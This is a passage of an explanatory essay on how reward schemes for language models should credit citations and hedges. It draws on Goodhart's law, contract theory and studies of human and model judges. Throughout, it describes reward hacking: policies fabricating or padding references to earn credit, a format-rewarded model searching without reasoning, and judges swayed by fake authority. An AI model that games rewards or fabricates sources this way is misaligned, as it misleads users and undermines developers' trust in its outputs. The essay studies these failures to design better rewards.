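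Developers may also want citations for reasons that have little to do with accuracy, for example because users expect them. Pritchard's solution to the puzzle about knowledge allows for such reasons. He argues that knowledge may be no better than true belief epistemically and still be better overall, because it has practical benefits. Sylvan makes a similar point with watches. A Rolex may be worth more than an identical watch from Casio because of its status and resale value, rather than the mere fact that a reliable maker produced it.

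The four-step argument therefore shows only that a citation that doesn't make an answer truer should earn nothing for accuracy. If the reward has a separate component for presentation, a developer could give the citation some credit there without contradicting the argument. There seems to be little reason to extend that credit to D, since users who ask for references presumably want ones that exist.

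Premise 3 raises a practical difficulty, because a judge who can't open the sources can't tell which citations make an answer truer. The judge may still do best to favour answers with citations, but that doesn't give the citation in D any value.

### Rewarding lucky guesses

If truth is all that earns reward, a policy that correctly guesses "1929" earns as much as one that has read Fleming's paper. Many people feel that the guess is missing something. Zagzebski explains this by saying that a knower deserves credit for reaching the truth, as an agent deserves credit for an act. Sosa, in *On Veritism. Pritchard's Defense*, imagines Big Brother brainwashing people into believing the whole *Encyclopedia Britannica*. He argues that this would not be entirely good even if every word were true.

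Developers, however, use rewards to train a model rather than to honour it, so they care whether rewarding lucky guesses leads to worse answers later. They can choose between outcome supervision, which rewards the final answer, and process supervision, which rewards the steps that lead to it.

Lucky guesses distort outcome supervision less than a single case suggests. If each correct answer earns one point, a policy that picks one of ten plausible years at random will score about 100 on 1,000 questions, while a policy that looks up the dates and gets 95 per cent right will score 950. Rewarding correct answers therefore already favours the reliable method, which needs no extra credit for being reliable.

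But outcome supervision still has gaps. If a wrong answer isn't penalized, a policy that can't determine the date gets a higher average reward for guessing than for answering "I don't know." And if a policy can already answer its training questions from memory, it gets no extra reward for looking the answers up, so it may never learn to use the sources it would need for harder questions.

Xu and colleagues tried to fill the second gap by adding process rewards. They trained a 7-billion-parameter search model with a weight of 1 on a correct final answer, 0.05 on reasoning that took account of the search results, and 0.02 on a final answer that followed from the reasoning just before it. The model answered an average of 44.5 per cent of questions correctly across seven question sets, against 43.1 per cent for Search-R1, the same model trained on outcomes alone. The score for using the search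 results rose from 0.608 to 0.693. The classifier that produced this score also supplied the reward for using them in training, so some of the rise may come from the model adapting to the classifier. The gain in correct answers doesn't have this problem, but it is small.

Process reward weights above 0.05 made performance worse, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the policy optimizing too heavily for those rewards. In early runs, applying the process rewards from the start also slightly reduced accuracy, so the researchers used only outcome rewards for the first pass through the training data and then phased in the process rewards.

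Xu and colleagues also tested a version of Search-R1 trained with an extra reward for following the prescribed format. It answered 43.6 per cent of questions correctly, slightly more than the 43.1 per cent without that reward. But its score fell from 0.808 to 0.150 on a measure of whether the reasoning just before the final answer contained that answer. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, this version wrote that it needed to find out, then correctly answered "Wilhelm Röntgen". After inspecting such cases, Xu and colleagues reported that it often kept searching, without reasoning about the results, until it ran out of searches and had to answer. The measure can miss a paraphrase, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

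The format reward required only that the output be correctly formatted, much as a presence criterion requires only a footnote. The process rewards that accompanied better results depended on whether the reasoning used the evidence and supported the answer. A developer who worries about lucky guesses can therefore reward steps as well as outcomes without crediting steps that contribute nothing to the answer.

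### Nothing, or less than nothing

Giving a feature no credit doesn't remove it. In the formula for the best policy under a divergence penalty, a score difference of zero leaves the odds of the feature unchanged. A policy that fabricated a reference in one answer in ten before training would still do so at the same rate afterward. With a β of 0.5, as in the earlier example, a penalty of 1.1 for each fabrication would divide the odds by nine and reduce the rate to about one in 82.

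Zero credit for failed citations also encourages gambling if supporting citations earn a reward. Let a supporting citation earn c and a failed one cost k, and let p be the chance that the citation a policy is about to add will support the claim. On average, adding it pays if

pc − (1 − p)k > 0, or equivalently p > k / (c + k)

If k is zero, a citation with any chance of supporting the claim raises the expected reward, so the policy does best by citing something every time. If k equals c, a citation raises the expected reward only when it is more likely than not to support the claim. If k is three times c, the chance must be above 75 per cent.

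However, too large a penalty can discourage good citations, because judges make mistakes. If a judge wrongly rejects one in ten supporting citations, a policy that gives only supporting citations averages 0.9c − 0.1k per citation. When k is more than nine times c, even this policy scores higher by not citing.

A feature that is merely unnecessary should earn no credit, but it doesn't need a penalty. If an answer cites five good sources for the capital of Germany, the four extra ones should not lower its score unless they make it hard to read. C and D do deserve a penalty, because C misrepresents what the real lysozyme paper shows and D makes a false statement about the literature by citing an invented article. It isn't obvious which penalty should be larger. Other writers may copy D's citation, but C's may deceive more readers because a quick search confirms that the paper exists.

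Credit for a hedge has to depend on the policy's record over many answers. If the policy hedges everything, the hedge should earn nothing in either E or F. If the policy hedges only where it is often wrong, and readers understand the hedge that way, F should get the same credit for its hedge as E, but none for the year.

DeVilling would also penalise overconfident claims even when they are correct. B would then score below E if the policy had only been guessing. This seems right in principle, because a guess stated flatly misleads readers about how far to trust it. But the judge would need to know how often the policy is right on similar questions. Otherwise, it would also penalise plain answers backed by good evidence.

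The table compares three ways of scoring the answers.

| Answer | Reward for the year only | Equal credit for every citation or hedge | Credit only where the feature works, with penalties for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1929, supporting citation | Year | Year and citation | Year and citation |
| B: 1929 alone | Year | Year | Year, less a penalty if the policy's record shows it was guessing |
| C: 1922, irrelevant citation | Nothing | Citation | Penalty |
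| D: 1922, fabricated citation | Nothing | Citation | Penalty |
| E: 1929, hedge | Year | Year and hedge | Year, plus the hedge if it fits the policy's record |
| F: 1922, same hedge | Nothing | Hedge | The hedge if it fits the policy's record |

The answer with the correct year and the imaginary Lancet article is harder to score. A reward for the year alone gives it full marks, and a reward that credits every citation equally gives it the same score as A. If fabrication carries a penalty, it scores below a plain "1929" from a policy with good evidence, as it should. Whether it should also score below a bare "1922" depends on what the user needs. Someone who only wants the date is better off with the right year and a bad reference, but someone who will copy the reference into a paper may not be.

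## Why a feature stops being evidence once it is rewarded

A judge who can't open the sources still has to score the answers, and the best argument for crediting citations is that such a judge should use every available sign of truth. Suppose half of a policy's answers are true, and 80 per cent of the true answers and 40 per cent of the false ones have a citation. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an answer with a citation is true:

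P(true | citation) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.67

An answer with a citation therefore has a 67 per cent chance of being true, and an answer without one has a 25 per cent chance, compared with 50 per cent before the judge checks for citations. A judge who has to choose between a true answer and a false one, and who picks the one with a citation or tosses a coin if both or neither has one, will be right 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a judge who ignores citations.

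This argument is hard to fault for answers that already exist, but a reward model's scores also change what the policy writes next. Suppose training leads the policy to attach a citation to every answer while making the same claims. Both 0.8 and 0.4 in the formula become 1, and the chance that an answer with a citation is true returns to 50 per cent. If each citation earns one point, the average reward for citations rises from 0.6 to 1. A judge who still relies on the old figures will believe that two thirds of the answers are true.

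The absence of a hedge can stop being evidence of truth in the same way. Suppose half of a policy's answers are true, and it hedges 20 per cent of the true ones and 60 per cent of the false ones. Then 67 per cent of its unhedged answers are true. If a judge penalises hedges for that reason, the policy will learn to drop them, and only half of its unhedged answers will then be true.

### When someone checks the source

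Now suppose the judge can open each source and check whether it backs the claim. The table divides 200 answers from the untrained policy by the result of this check. The figures are invented but match the percentages above.

| Answer | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation whose source backs the claim | 70 | 10 | 87.5% |
| Citation whose source does not back the claim | 10 | 30 | 25% |
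| No citation | 20 | 60 | 25% |

An answer whose citation fails the check is just as likely to be true as an answer with no citation. Statisticians say that the check screens off the presence of a citation, meaning that once we know the result of the check, knowing that an answer has a citation doesn't help us judge whether it is true. The check also remains a better guide to truth after training. If the policy attaches useless references to the 80 answers that had none, answers with supporting citations are still true 87.5 per cent of the time, and the rest 25 per cent.

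Screening off will rarely be this exact. If a policy fabricates references mainly on subjects it knows little about, answers with failed citations will be true less often than answers with none, so a failed citation should count against an answer. Errors by the judge have the opposite effect. If the judge wrongly rejects one in ten supporting citations, 17 of the 48 answers with rejected citations (35 per cent) will be true, so the mere presence of a citation would again be weak evidence that an answer is true.

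Economists have a similar result about pay. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, considered an employer who sees a worker's output but not the worker's effort, and asked when pay should also depend on some further signal. His answer, now called the informativeness principle, is that the signal is valuable if and only if it carries information about effort that output does not. It is worthless if the joint probability of output x and signal y, given effort a, splits into two factors:

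f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x, a)

Effort appears only in the factor that leaves out y, so an employer who knows x learns nothing more about effort from y. Holmström's (2016) Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, illustrates this with burglary insurance. Suppose precautions make a break-in less likely but don't affect how much the burglar takes. The insurer should then charge a fixed deductible for any break-in and pay the rest of the loss, because the size of the loss contains no further information about precautions. Similarly, if checking the source reveals everything a citation can show about how carefully the policy model worked, the reward shouldn't also depend on whether there is a citation.

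Holmström's principle supports rewarding citations that the judge can't check, but only while they vary with the research behind them. He proved that any informative signal has positive value, however noisy, if it costs nothing to obtain and use. The proof assumes that the worker's effort has a single best level under the original contract, which he admits is hard to verify in general. More importantly for citations, his worker chooses only how hard to work, and can't produce a good signal in any other way. A policy can produce a citation without doing the research that a citation usually indicates. Once it cites every time, the signal no longer varies with the research and is worthless by the same principle.

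### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides such failures into four kinds, which often occur together.

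Regressional failure happens because a measure is the sum of what one wants and some noise, so choosing the highest scores also favors answers whose scores were raised by noise. Suppose a judge rates how well sourced each answer looks, and the ratings reflect real quality and random error in equal parts, both normally distributed. An answer rated 2 points above average will be, on average, only 1 point above average in quality. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid this. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest kind to beat, because Bayes' rule shows how far to discount a high score. Both can be true, because a discount corrects the judge's expectations without making the measure more exact. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that this kind doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. That seems right for citations, where the problem is that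 the correlation between citations and quality disappears.

In extremal failure, optimization pushes the measure beyond the range in which anyone observed its relation to the goal. If labelers saw answers with up to three references and preferred those with more, a reward model might score every extra reference as an improvement. A policy could then attach thirty references to one sentence about Fleming, though no labeler rated an answer like that. Likewise, one "probably" may signal care in ordinary text, but five in a sentence do not. Wang and colleagues describe this failure in RLHF, where strong optimization moves the policy towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data.

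Over-optimization can be useless or harmful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls these the weak and strong forms of the law, and proves that which one occurs depends on how common very large gaps are between the measure and the goal. The policy that cites every time is a weak case, since half its answers are true both before and after optimization. It would become a strong case if the credit for citations led the policy to replace true claims with false ones that it could attach a reference to.

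Causal failure occurs when someone changes a measure without changing what links it to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters test scores, which doesn't help anyone learn. Knowing a subject well may lead a policy both to answer correctly and to cite sources, but a program that appends a reference to every answer doesn't increase the policy's knowledge. Similarly, a developer who makes a policy begin every answer with "I think" adds the words without adding the doubt that usually prompts them.

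Raising a case's score on a measure has different effects from selecting cases that already score well. Suppose the policy writes many drafts of each answer and the developer keeps one that has a citation. If the 80 and 40 per cent figures hold among drafts for the same question, 67 per cent of the kept answers will be true. If the developer instead adds a citation to a randomly chosen draft, the share of true answers stays at 50 per cent.

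Reinforcement learning can select answers that already have citations or teach the policy to add them. Under a divergence penalty, a flat citation credit multiplies the probability of every cited answer to a question by the same factor in the optimal policy, which amounts to selection. So the fall to 50 per cent isn't inevitable. But if the policy cites mainly on subjects it knows well, citations correlate with truth only across questions. All drafts for the same question are then about equally likely to be true, so choosing one with a citation doesn't improve accuracy. Training can also teach the policy a general habit of adding references, because the same parameters produce all its answers.

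The remaining kind, adversarial failure, involves someone else with different goals. A company that wants chatbots to recommend its product might publish advertisements disguised as research, knowing that developers reward answers with sources. Manheim and Garrabrant also include the "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story that the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. A policy that fabricates references because they earn credit resembles the breeders, although it need not intend to deceive anyone. *Some Comments* criticizes the adversarial category as too broad to be very useful. Manheim and Garrabrant say that such failures can work through any of the other three mechanisms, so the label mostly identifies who caused the failure.

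### How much weight to give a sign that can be faked

A judge who can't check sources might give citations some credit, but less than the data would justify. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) analyses a general version of this choice. Its examples include a search engine that ranks websites by text that their owners can rewrite, and a college that admits students by test scores.

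In their model, each agent has a natural level n of some observable quantity and a gaming ability g. The designer gives the quantity a weight w, and the agent responds by displaying

x = n + m × w × g

where m measures how easy the quantity is to manipulate. The designer then gives each agent a score, equal to w × x plus a constant, and wants it to be as close as possible to n. For citations, n could be how well sourced an answer would be if citations earned nothing, and g could be how easily the policy can add references on that subject.

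Frankel and Kartik consider a case where m is 1, and n and g are independent and vary equally. If the designer ignores x, agents have no reason to manipulate it, so x equals n and a regression on the data gives a weight of 1. When the designer applies that weight, agents start gaming and x becomes noisier. If the designer keeps collecting new data and refitting, the weights go 1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.61, 0.73 and so on, settling at about 0.68. A developer who repeatedly collects comparisons of the latest policy's answers and refits the reward model is doing something similar.

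But 0.68 is still too high, and the best weight is 0.59. The table, calculated from their formulas, splits the average squared error into two parts, both in units of the variance of n. One part comes from the noise that gaming adds to x, and the other from not using x in the way that best fits the resulting data.

| Weight | Error from noisy data | Error from misusing the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
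| 0 (ignore the sign) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.59 (best) | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 (repeated refitting) | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 1 (naive) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

In this case the naive weight is no better than ignoring the sign. At 0.68 the designer uses the data as well as possible, so lowering the weight slightly does almost no harm. It also reduces gaming, which makes the data more informative, and this benefit outweighs the harm. But the designer has to commit to the lower weight. With agents responding to 0.59, a new regression would give a weight of 0.74, and if agents expected the designer to adopt it, they would game more.

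The result doesn't always imply a weight below the naive one. If the agents who game most tend to have the lowest natural levels, the best weight can be above 1, although it is still lower than the weight a regression on the resulting data would give.

The conclusion can reverse if the designer values gaming ability itself, as a college might if students who prepare well for tests also do well in their courses. In the worked case, this happens when gaming ability makes up more than about 38 per cent of what the designer wants to match. The conclusion can also reverse if the designer wants x to be high. So a developer who wants more citations because users like them may have reason to increase the credit, even though this doesn't make the scores a better guide to truth.

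The noise in this model comes from differences between agents. If everyone exaggerated by the same amount, the designer could subtract the exaggeration. A developer usually trains one policy at a time, so the differences would have to be between subjects or kinds of question. Citations also have an upper limit that x does not, because a judge who only looks for a citation can only reward its presence. Once every answer has one, the judge can't use citations to tell answers apart, even if all the answers gained them equally easily. Frankel and Kartik report a version of their result for a simple model with this kind of limit.

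They also suggest reducing the weight most for the signs that are easiest to manipulate. In their example, a credit score should rely relatively more on the length of a borrower's credit history than on current credit use if the history is harder to manipulate. By the same reasoning, a passage that backs the claim should count for more than a footnote, since a policy can produce a footnote without finding a source.

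### Effort moves to what earns credit

Rewarding citations can also draw effort away from accuracy. Holmström's lecture describes his 1991 work with Paul Milgrom on jobs that consist of several tasks. In one example, a salesperson's employer can count sales exactly but has only unreliable evidence, such as customer complaints, of what the salesperson does for the firm's reputation. If time spent on one task makes the other harder, the employer should pay less per sale than the sale is worth. A small cut in the sales bonus barely reduces sales, but the salesperson spends more time on reputation. If the two tasks compete directly for the same time and the employer can't measure reputation at all, it may be best to pay no bonus for either. The salesperson may still do some of both, because most people are willing to do some work without a bonus.

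The presence of a citation resembles sales in this example, while truth resembles reputation. A simple calculation shows how the best bonus depends on the cost of faking. Suppose a worker can do useful work e₁ or manipulate the measure by an amount e₂. The measure is e₁ + e₂, but the employer values only e₁. If each activity costs the worker half its square, a bonus of b per unit leads to e₁ = e₂ = b. The net benefit is

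b − b²/2 − b²/2 = b − b²

which is greatest when b is 0.5 and falls to zero when b is 1. If manipulation costs only a quarter as much, the worker does four times as much of it and the best bonus drops to 0.2.

The divergence penalty, which discourages large changes in behaviour, is the closest thing a policy has to the limits that fatigue and time place on human effort. Adding a reference to an answer may need only a small change, while getting more answers right may require a search or knowledge the policy lacks. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that policies exaggerate surface features because these are easier to produce than better reasoning.

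The payment scheme should therefore account for everything the worker can do, since changing the reward for one activity affects the others. The same can happen in training. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found that penalizing length made a policy's answers shorter but also made the policy overconfident. Similarly, a developer who stops rewarding citations may find the policy producing some other sign of authority that is still rewarded.

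### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Developers sometimes add bonuses to a reward to guide learning, without meaning to change what the system ultimately learns to do. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out when this is safe for an agent that earns rewards as it moves between states. A robot that earns a point for every step towards a door, and loses nothing for stepping away, can collect points forever by walking back and forth. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures to bonuses that lack a form they call potential-based.

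To construct such a bonus, the developer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. If γ is 1 and the potential rises as the robot approaches the door, a step away costs exactly what a step closer earned. Over a complete route, the intermediate potentials cancel and the total bonus depends only on where the robot starts and finishes. If every route has the same start and the final potential is always zero, every route gets the same total, so the bonus can't change which one is best.

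For a policy writing an answer in steps, the potential might be 1.1 while the unfinished text contains a citation and 0 otherwise. Adding a citation would earn 1.1 points, but finishing the answer would take them away. Such a bonus could help an algorithm learn about citations sooner without raising the total score of an answer that contains one. Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for some learning algorithms, potential-based bonuses have the same effect as changing the learner's initial estimates of future reward.

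A flat citation bonus is different because the policy keeps it. With the earlier credits of 0.8 for the right year and 1.1 for any citation, a bare "1929" scores 0.8 and "1929" with the fabricated Lancet article scores 1.9. The bare answer was among the highest-scoring answers before the bonus, but no longer is. Cutting the bonus to 0.5 would prevent a false answer with a citation from outscoring the bare true one, but the true answer with a fabricated reference would still tie with the properly cited one for the highest score.

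In most RLHF, the reward model scores only the finished answer. Lamparth and colleagues point out that potential-based shaping then reduces to adding the same amount to every answer to a given question. A developer could add 1.1 to all six answers about Fleming without changing the best policy, but adding it only to those with citations can change it. According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, without knowing more about the task, one can't rule out that a bonus that isn't potential-based will make an inferior policy optimal. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also preserves the best policy in that paper's setting, but when training includes a divergence penalty, doubling the scores has the same effect as halving the penalty's weight, β, and lets the policy move further from its starting point.

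A potential-based bonus preserves the best policy under the original reward, so it won't correct a reward model that already gives higher scores to answers with fabricated references. It also doesn't guarantee that a real training run, which may stop early, will reach that policy.

### Where a policy differs from an employee

In Holmström's model, the worker dislikes both effort and risk. Extra signals are valuable because they let the employer reward effort with less risk to the worker, and Holmström notes that the problem can be avoided if the worker doesn't mind risk. A policy has no income to protect, and training aims to raise its average reward. Random errors in a check on truth can slow training, but the developer doesn't have to compensate the policy for them. This weakens the economic case for adding every informative signal to the reward. If the developer has an unbiased check on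 truth, even a noisy one, citations can at most speed up learning. Citations matter more without such a check, but then the developer also has no good way to notice that they have stopped indicating truth.

In Frankel and Kartik's model, agents know the designer's rule and respond to it as well as they can, whereas a policy may not know how its answers are scored. A policy that never fabricates a reference during training is also never rewarded for it. It may therefore exploit a citation bonus less than their model predicts. But a long training run samples many answers, and some may earn credit in ways the developer never thought of. Developers can commit to a rule more easily than most employers can, because they can keep the weights in the reward fixed.

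A more important difference is that Frankel and Kartik treat manipulation as pure gaming, which never improves what the designer cares about. Trying to earn a citation bonus can improve an answer, as when the hospital assistant corrected mistakes because it had to open a record to find its number. That gain depended on the assistant reading the record before it answered. If it had written the answer first and then looked up a number to attach, it would have earned the same bonus, but its answers would have been no more accurate.

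## Citations: what human and model judges reward

The earlier examples used an invented credit of 1.1 for a citation. Researchers have estimated the real credit from people's votes, and have tested model judges by adding or altering references and checking whether the verdict changed.

### Votes from the public

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes on chatbots that search the web. Visitors to their site typed a question, saw answers from two unnamed models side by side, and could vote for the answer they preferred. About 11,650 people from 136 countries used the site between March and May 2025.

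The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, much as a developer would when training a reward model, and added measurable features of the answers, such as the number of citations. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209. The researchers scaled the differences between answers before fitting, so this is not the credit for a single citation. If they scaled by the standard deviation, which is common, an answer one standard deviation ahead in citations would get 55 per cent of the votes against an otherwise equal answer. Length had a larger coefficient of 0.334, which corresponds to 58 per cent. The credit for citations was largest on questions that asked for analysis and was not significant on requests for practical guidance, such as help with debugging.

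Even this modest credit could change a policy in training. With β = 0.5, as in the earlier example, a credit of 0.209 makes the odds of the answer with more citations about 1.5 times as high.

To find out whether voters cared if the sources backed the claims, Miroyan and colleagues had a language model match each claim with its citation in 780 of the conversations, read the cited web page, and label it as supporting the claim, contradicting it, or irrelevant to it. Human experts checked a subset of the labels. The coefficient was 0.285 for the number of supporting citations and 0.273 for the number of irrelevant ones. The coefficient for contradicting citations was not significant.

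If these coefficients applied to the Fleming question, citing the lysozyme paper would help answer C about as much as citing the real penicillin paper would help answer A. It might help more if the researchers scaled each citation count by its own spread and the number of irrelevant citations varies less between answers than the number of supporting ones. Similar coefficients would then mean that one extra irrelevant citation is worth more votes than one extra supporting citation.

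Miroyan and colleagues inspected some of the irrelevant citations and found that models had invented connections, cited pages on loosely related subjects, or drawn conclusions that went slightly beyond the page's content. A voter would have to read the page closely to notice this last problem.

With the number of citations held constant, voters favoured answers that cited technical sites such as Stack Overflow (0.073), blogs and forums (0.061) and social media (0.057), and disfavoured those citing Wikipedia (−0.071). The researchers suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or not updated quickly enough to cover the news. So people may care whether a source looks suitable, even if they rarely check whether it supports the claim.

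All these figures are correlations, as the researchers stress. Voters may have liked answers with many irrelevant citations because those answers covered more ground. The votes are also partly a matter of taste. When three experts judged 100 of the comparisons, they agreed with the voters 68 per cent of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

### Votes from researchers

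Hou and colleagues studied the same question with expert raters and got a different result. They used two collections of answers to scientific questions. They took 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, where 102 researchers judged answers from 23 models, and 169 from ResearchQA, where 31 PhD-level annotators judged answers from only two models.

Their analysis separates the number of citations from their diversity, which they define as

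diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites four papers once each has a diversity of 2. An answer that cites one paper four times has a diversity of 0, although it has just as many citations.

The table shows how an answer's chance of winning changes, in percentage points, when it moves one standard deviation further ahead of its rival on one feature and the other features stay the same. An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect. Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Skywork are the language models that Hou and colleagues used to judge the same pairs of answers. A mismatch is a numbered marker in the text with no entry in the reference list, or an entry with no marker.

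| Judge | SciArena: diversity | SciArena: number | SciArena: length | ResearchQA: diversity | ResearchQA: number | ResearchQA: mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | +1.8* | −3.5* | −1.2 | +11.7* | −6.5* | −10.1* |
| Llama | +7.5* | −2.1* | +10.1* | +7.8* | +0.7 | +0.1 |
| Gemma | +5.2* | +1.4 | +11.1* | +8.8* | +1.5 | −2.3 |
| Qwen | +6.2* | −0.4 | +9.4* | +4.4 | −0.7 | +0.4 |
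| Skywork | +7.0* | −12.8* | 0.0 | +0.3 | −2.3 | +1.2 |

In both collections, the human experts preferred more varied sources but fewer citations overall. The effects look larger in ResearchQA, but with only 169 comparisons the estimates are imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the number of citations there is −12.9 to −0.05, which barely excludes zero. The interval for source diversity in SciArena, 0.06 to 3.5, also barely excludes zero.

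On SciArena, all four model judges favoured diverse citations more strongly than the experts did, but they differed on the number of citations. Skywork penalised extra citations heavily, Llama penalised them slightly, and Gemma and Qwen showed no significant preference. Skywork was the only judge that its developers had trained specifically as a reward model, and the only one that didn't favour longer answers on SciArena. Most of Skywork's penalty disappeared on ResearchQA, and it is only one model, so these results don't show that reward models in general penalise citations.

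The experts significantly penalised mismatches and none of the models did, even though a judge can find a mismatch without opening any sources. The models also gave more weight than the experts to how much of an answer's content its rival lacked. On SciArena, one standard deviation more of such content raised an answer's chance of winning by 9 to 18 percentage points with the models and by 4 with the experts.

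### Reconciling the two results

The public seems to reward more citations and the experts fewer, but the two studies don't measure quite the same thing. If an answer that cites four papers once each is changed to cite eight papers once each, it gains citations, which the experts dislike, but also diversity, which they like. If it instead cites the original four papers twice each, only the number of citations rises. The experts' dislike of extra citations may therefore be partly a dislike of repeated ones. Miroyan and colleagues' estimate did not separate repeated citations from citations of additional sources, so their voters could share this dislike and still prefer answers that draw on more sources.

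Length may also explain some of the difference, because longer answers have room for more citations and the public liked longer answers. Hou and colleagues held length constant, but Miroyan and colleagues do not appear to have done so when they compared supporting with irrelevant citations. They may therefore have attributed some of the effect of length to citations.

The answers in the two studies also differed. In SciArena, both models in a comparison worked from the same set of retrieved papers, and Hou and colleagues kept only pairs in which both answers had at least one citation, so their estimates can't show what an answer gains from having citations rather than none. In *Search Arena*, each model did its own searching, and models that read more web pages also cited more. One Perplexity model won 63.9 per cent of its comparisons with a large amount of search material and 57.6 per cent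 with a medium amount. Public voters who preferred the answer with more citations may therefore sometimes have been rewarding better research.

The raters also differed. Members of the public voted on answers to their own questions, often on subjects they presumably knew little about, and links may have reassured them. Researchers who read scientific papers for a living may see the same links as clutter, or recognise that many of the cited papers are irrelevant.

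Hou and colleagues didn't measure whether the cited sources supported the claims. The experts had access to those sources and may have given less credit to citations that failed to back the claim, but the penalty for mismatches shows only that they noticed inconsistencies visible on the page. These studies provide no direct evidence that experts would score answer A above answer C if both gave the same year.

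### Altered references

Hou and colleagues also ran an experiment on the four model judges. For each ResearchQA comparison, they picked one answer at random and altered its reference list, leaving the text and its citation markers unchanged. They changed publication years to future years or incorrect past ones, scrambled the words in titles, or swapped the links so that titles led to the wrong papers. Unlike the estimates from votes, the experiment isolates the alteration's effect on the verdict.

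Scrambling the titles or introducing either kind of wrong year lowered an answer's chance of winning by 5.9 to 20.1 points, depending on the judge and the alteration. When a judge had preferred the same answer in both prompt orders, scrambling that answer's titles made the judge switch in at least one order in 36 to 46 per cent of comparisons. So these judges react to more than the presence of a reference list.

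It is less clear what the judges react to. Swapped links lowered an answer's chance of winning by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the effect was significant only for Gemma and Skywork. A swapped link leads readers to the wrong paper, whereas they can still reach the right one through the link beside a scrambled title. The judges could not open the links, so they may have been unable to notice the swaps.

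Wrong past years also hurt an answer more than future years did, by 2.7 to 9.2 points. This is odd, because a future year is obviously impossible, while a judge would need to know the paper to tell that a past year is wrong. Perhaps an old date makes a source look outdated and a future one makes it look recent. Hou and colleagues conclude only that the judges are sensitive to such changes, and leave open how much the judges' preferences depend on whether a citation is valid. They suggest giving model judges access to the cited documents.

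### Fake authority

Other researchers have done the opposite, adding an impressive but worthless source to an answer. They call a judge's tendency to favour such answers authority bias. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) trace the finding to experiments by Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues (2024), which showed that fabricated citations could make model judges less accurate.

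Ye and colleagues asked six model judges to compare 150 pairs of answers, then added a fake citation to one answer in each pair and asked again. The judges kept their original verdict in 66 to 87 per cent of the pairs. Some verdicts would have changed anyway, because the judges' answers are partly random. When the researchers repeated the same question unchanged, on a larger set of similar pairs, the judges kept their verdict 86 to 93 per cent of the time. The gap between the two rates was 24 percentage points for ChatGPT and 1 point for GPT-4-Turbo.

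A fake web address changed fewer verdicts than a fake book or quotation. Ye and colleagues also read some of the judges' explanations and found that the judges gave the citations as a reason for their choice. The rates of changed verdicts measure instability more than error, though, because a verdict can change without moving towards the worse answer.

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, measured errors directly to test whether models that write out their reasoning before answering resist authority better than ordinary ones. Their five judges included two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model derived from it. Four question sets came from preference data, where the right answer is the one marked as preferred. The other four contained multiple-choice questions with ten options and one correct answer. In all eight sets, the researchers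 added statements that gave unearned authority to a wrong answer.

The table gives the average accuracy of the five judges. The last column comes from a separate test in the same paper, which measured the effect of claims about majority opinion. The judges also answered the unaltered questions for that test.

| Question set | Unaltered | With authority added to a wrong answer | Change in points | Unaltered, in the separate test |
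|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerton-DPO (preferences) | 66% | 74% | +8 | 73% |
| Orca-DPO (preferences) | 71% | 73% | +2 | 72% |
| Py-DPO (preferences) | 75% | 74% | −1 | 76% |
| Truthy-DPO (preferences) | 65% | 64% | −1 | 64% |
| Mathematics | 61% | 47% | −14 | 57% |
| Chemistry | 55% | 39% | −16 | 50% |
| History | 68% | 51% | −17 | 73% |
| Psychology | 77% | 66% | −11 | 79% |

The 8-point rise on Emerton-DPO is surprising, since the added authority always favoured the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that an expert's name may prompt a judge to check the claim more thoroughly, but this is conjecture. The starting figure of 66 per cent may instead have been unusually low. The same judges scored 73 per cent on the unaltered set in the separate test, and the gain from that baseline is only 1 point.

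The losses on factual questions are more robust. Measured from the figures in the last column, they would still be 10 points in mathematics, 11 in chemistry, 22 in history and 13 in psychology. These losses are more worrying for anyone who wants a reward to track truth, because these questions have correct answers.

Reasoning helped on some subjects. In mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 lost 3 points, while DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model from the same family, lost 27. In chemistry, R1 lost 13 and V3 lost 31. But in history and psychology the two lost almost the same amount, and the smaller reasoning model did worse than its ordinary counterpart on three of the four subjects. One explanation is that a judge can do a calculation itself and disregard the expert, but reasoning can't supply a fact the judge doesn't know, such as a date or the answer to the Fleming question.

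### Warning the judge

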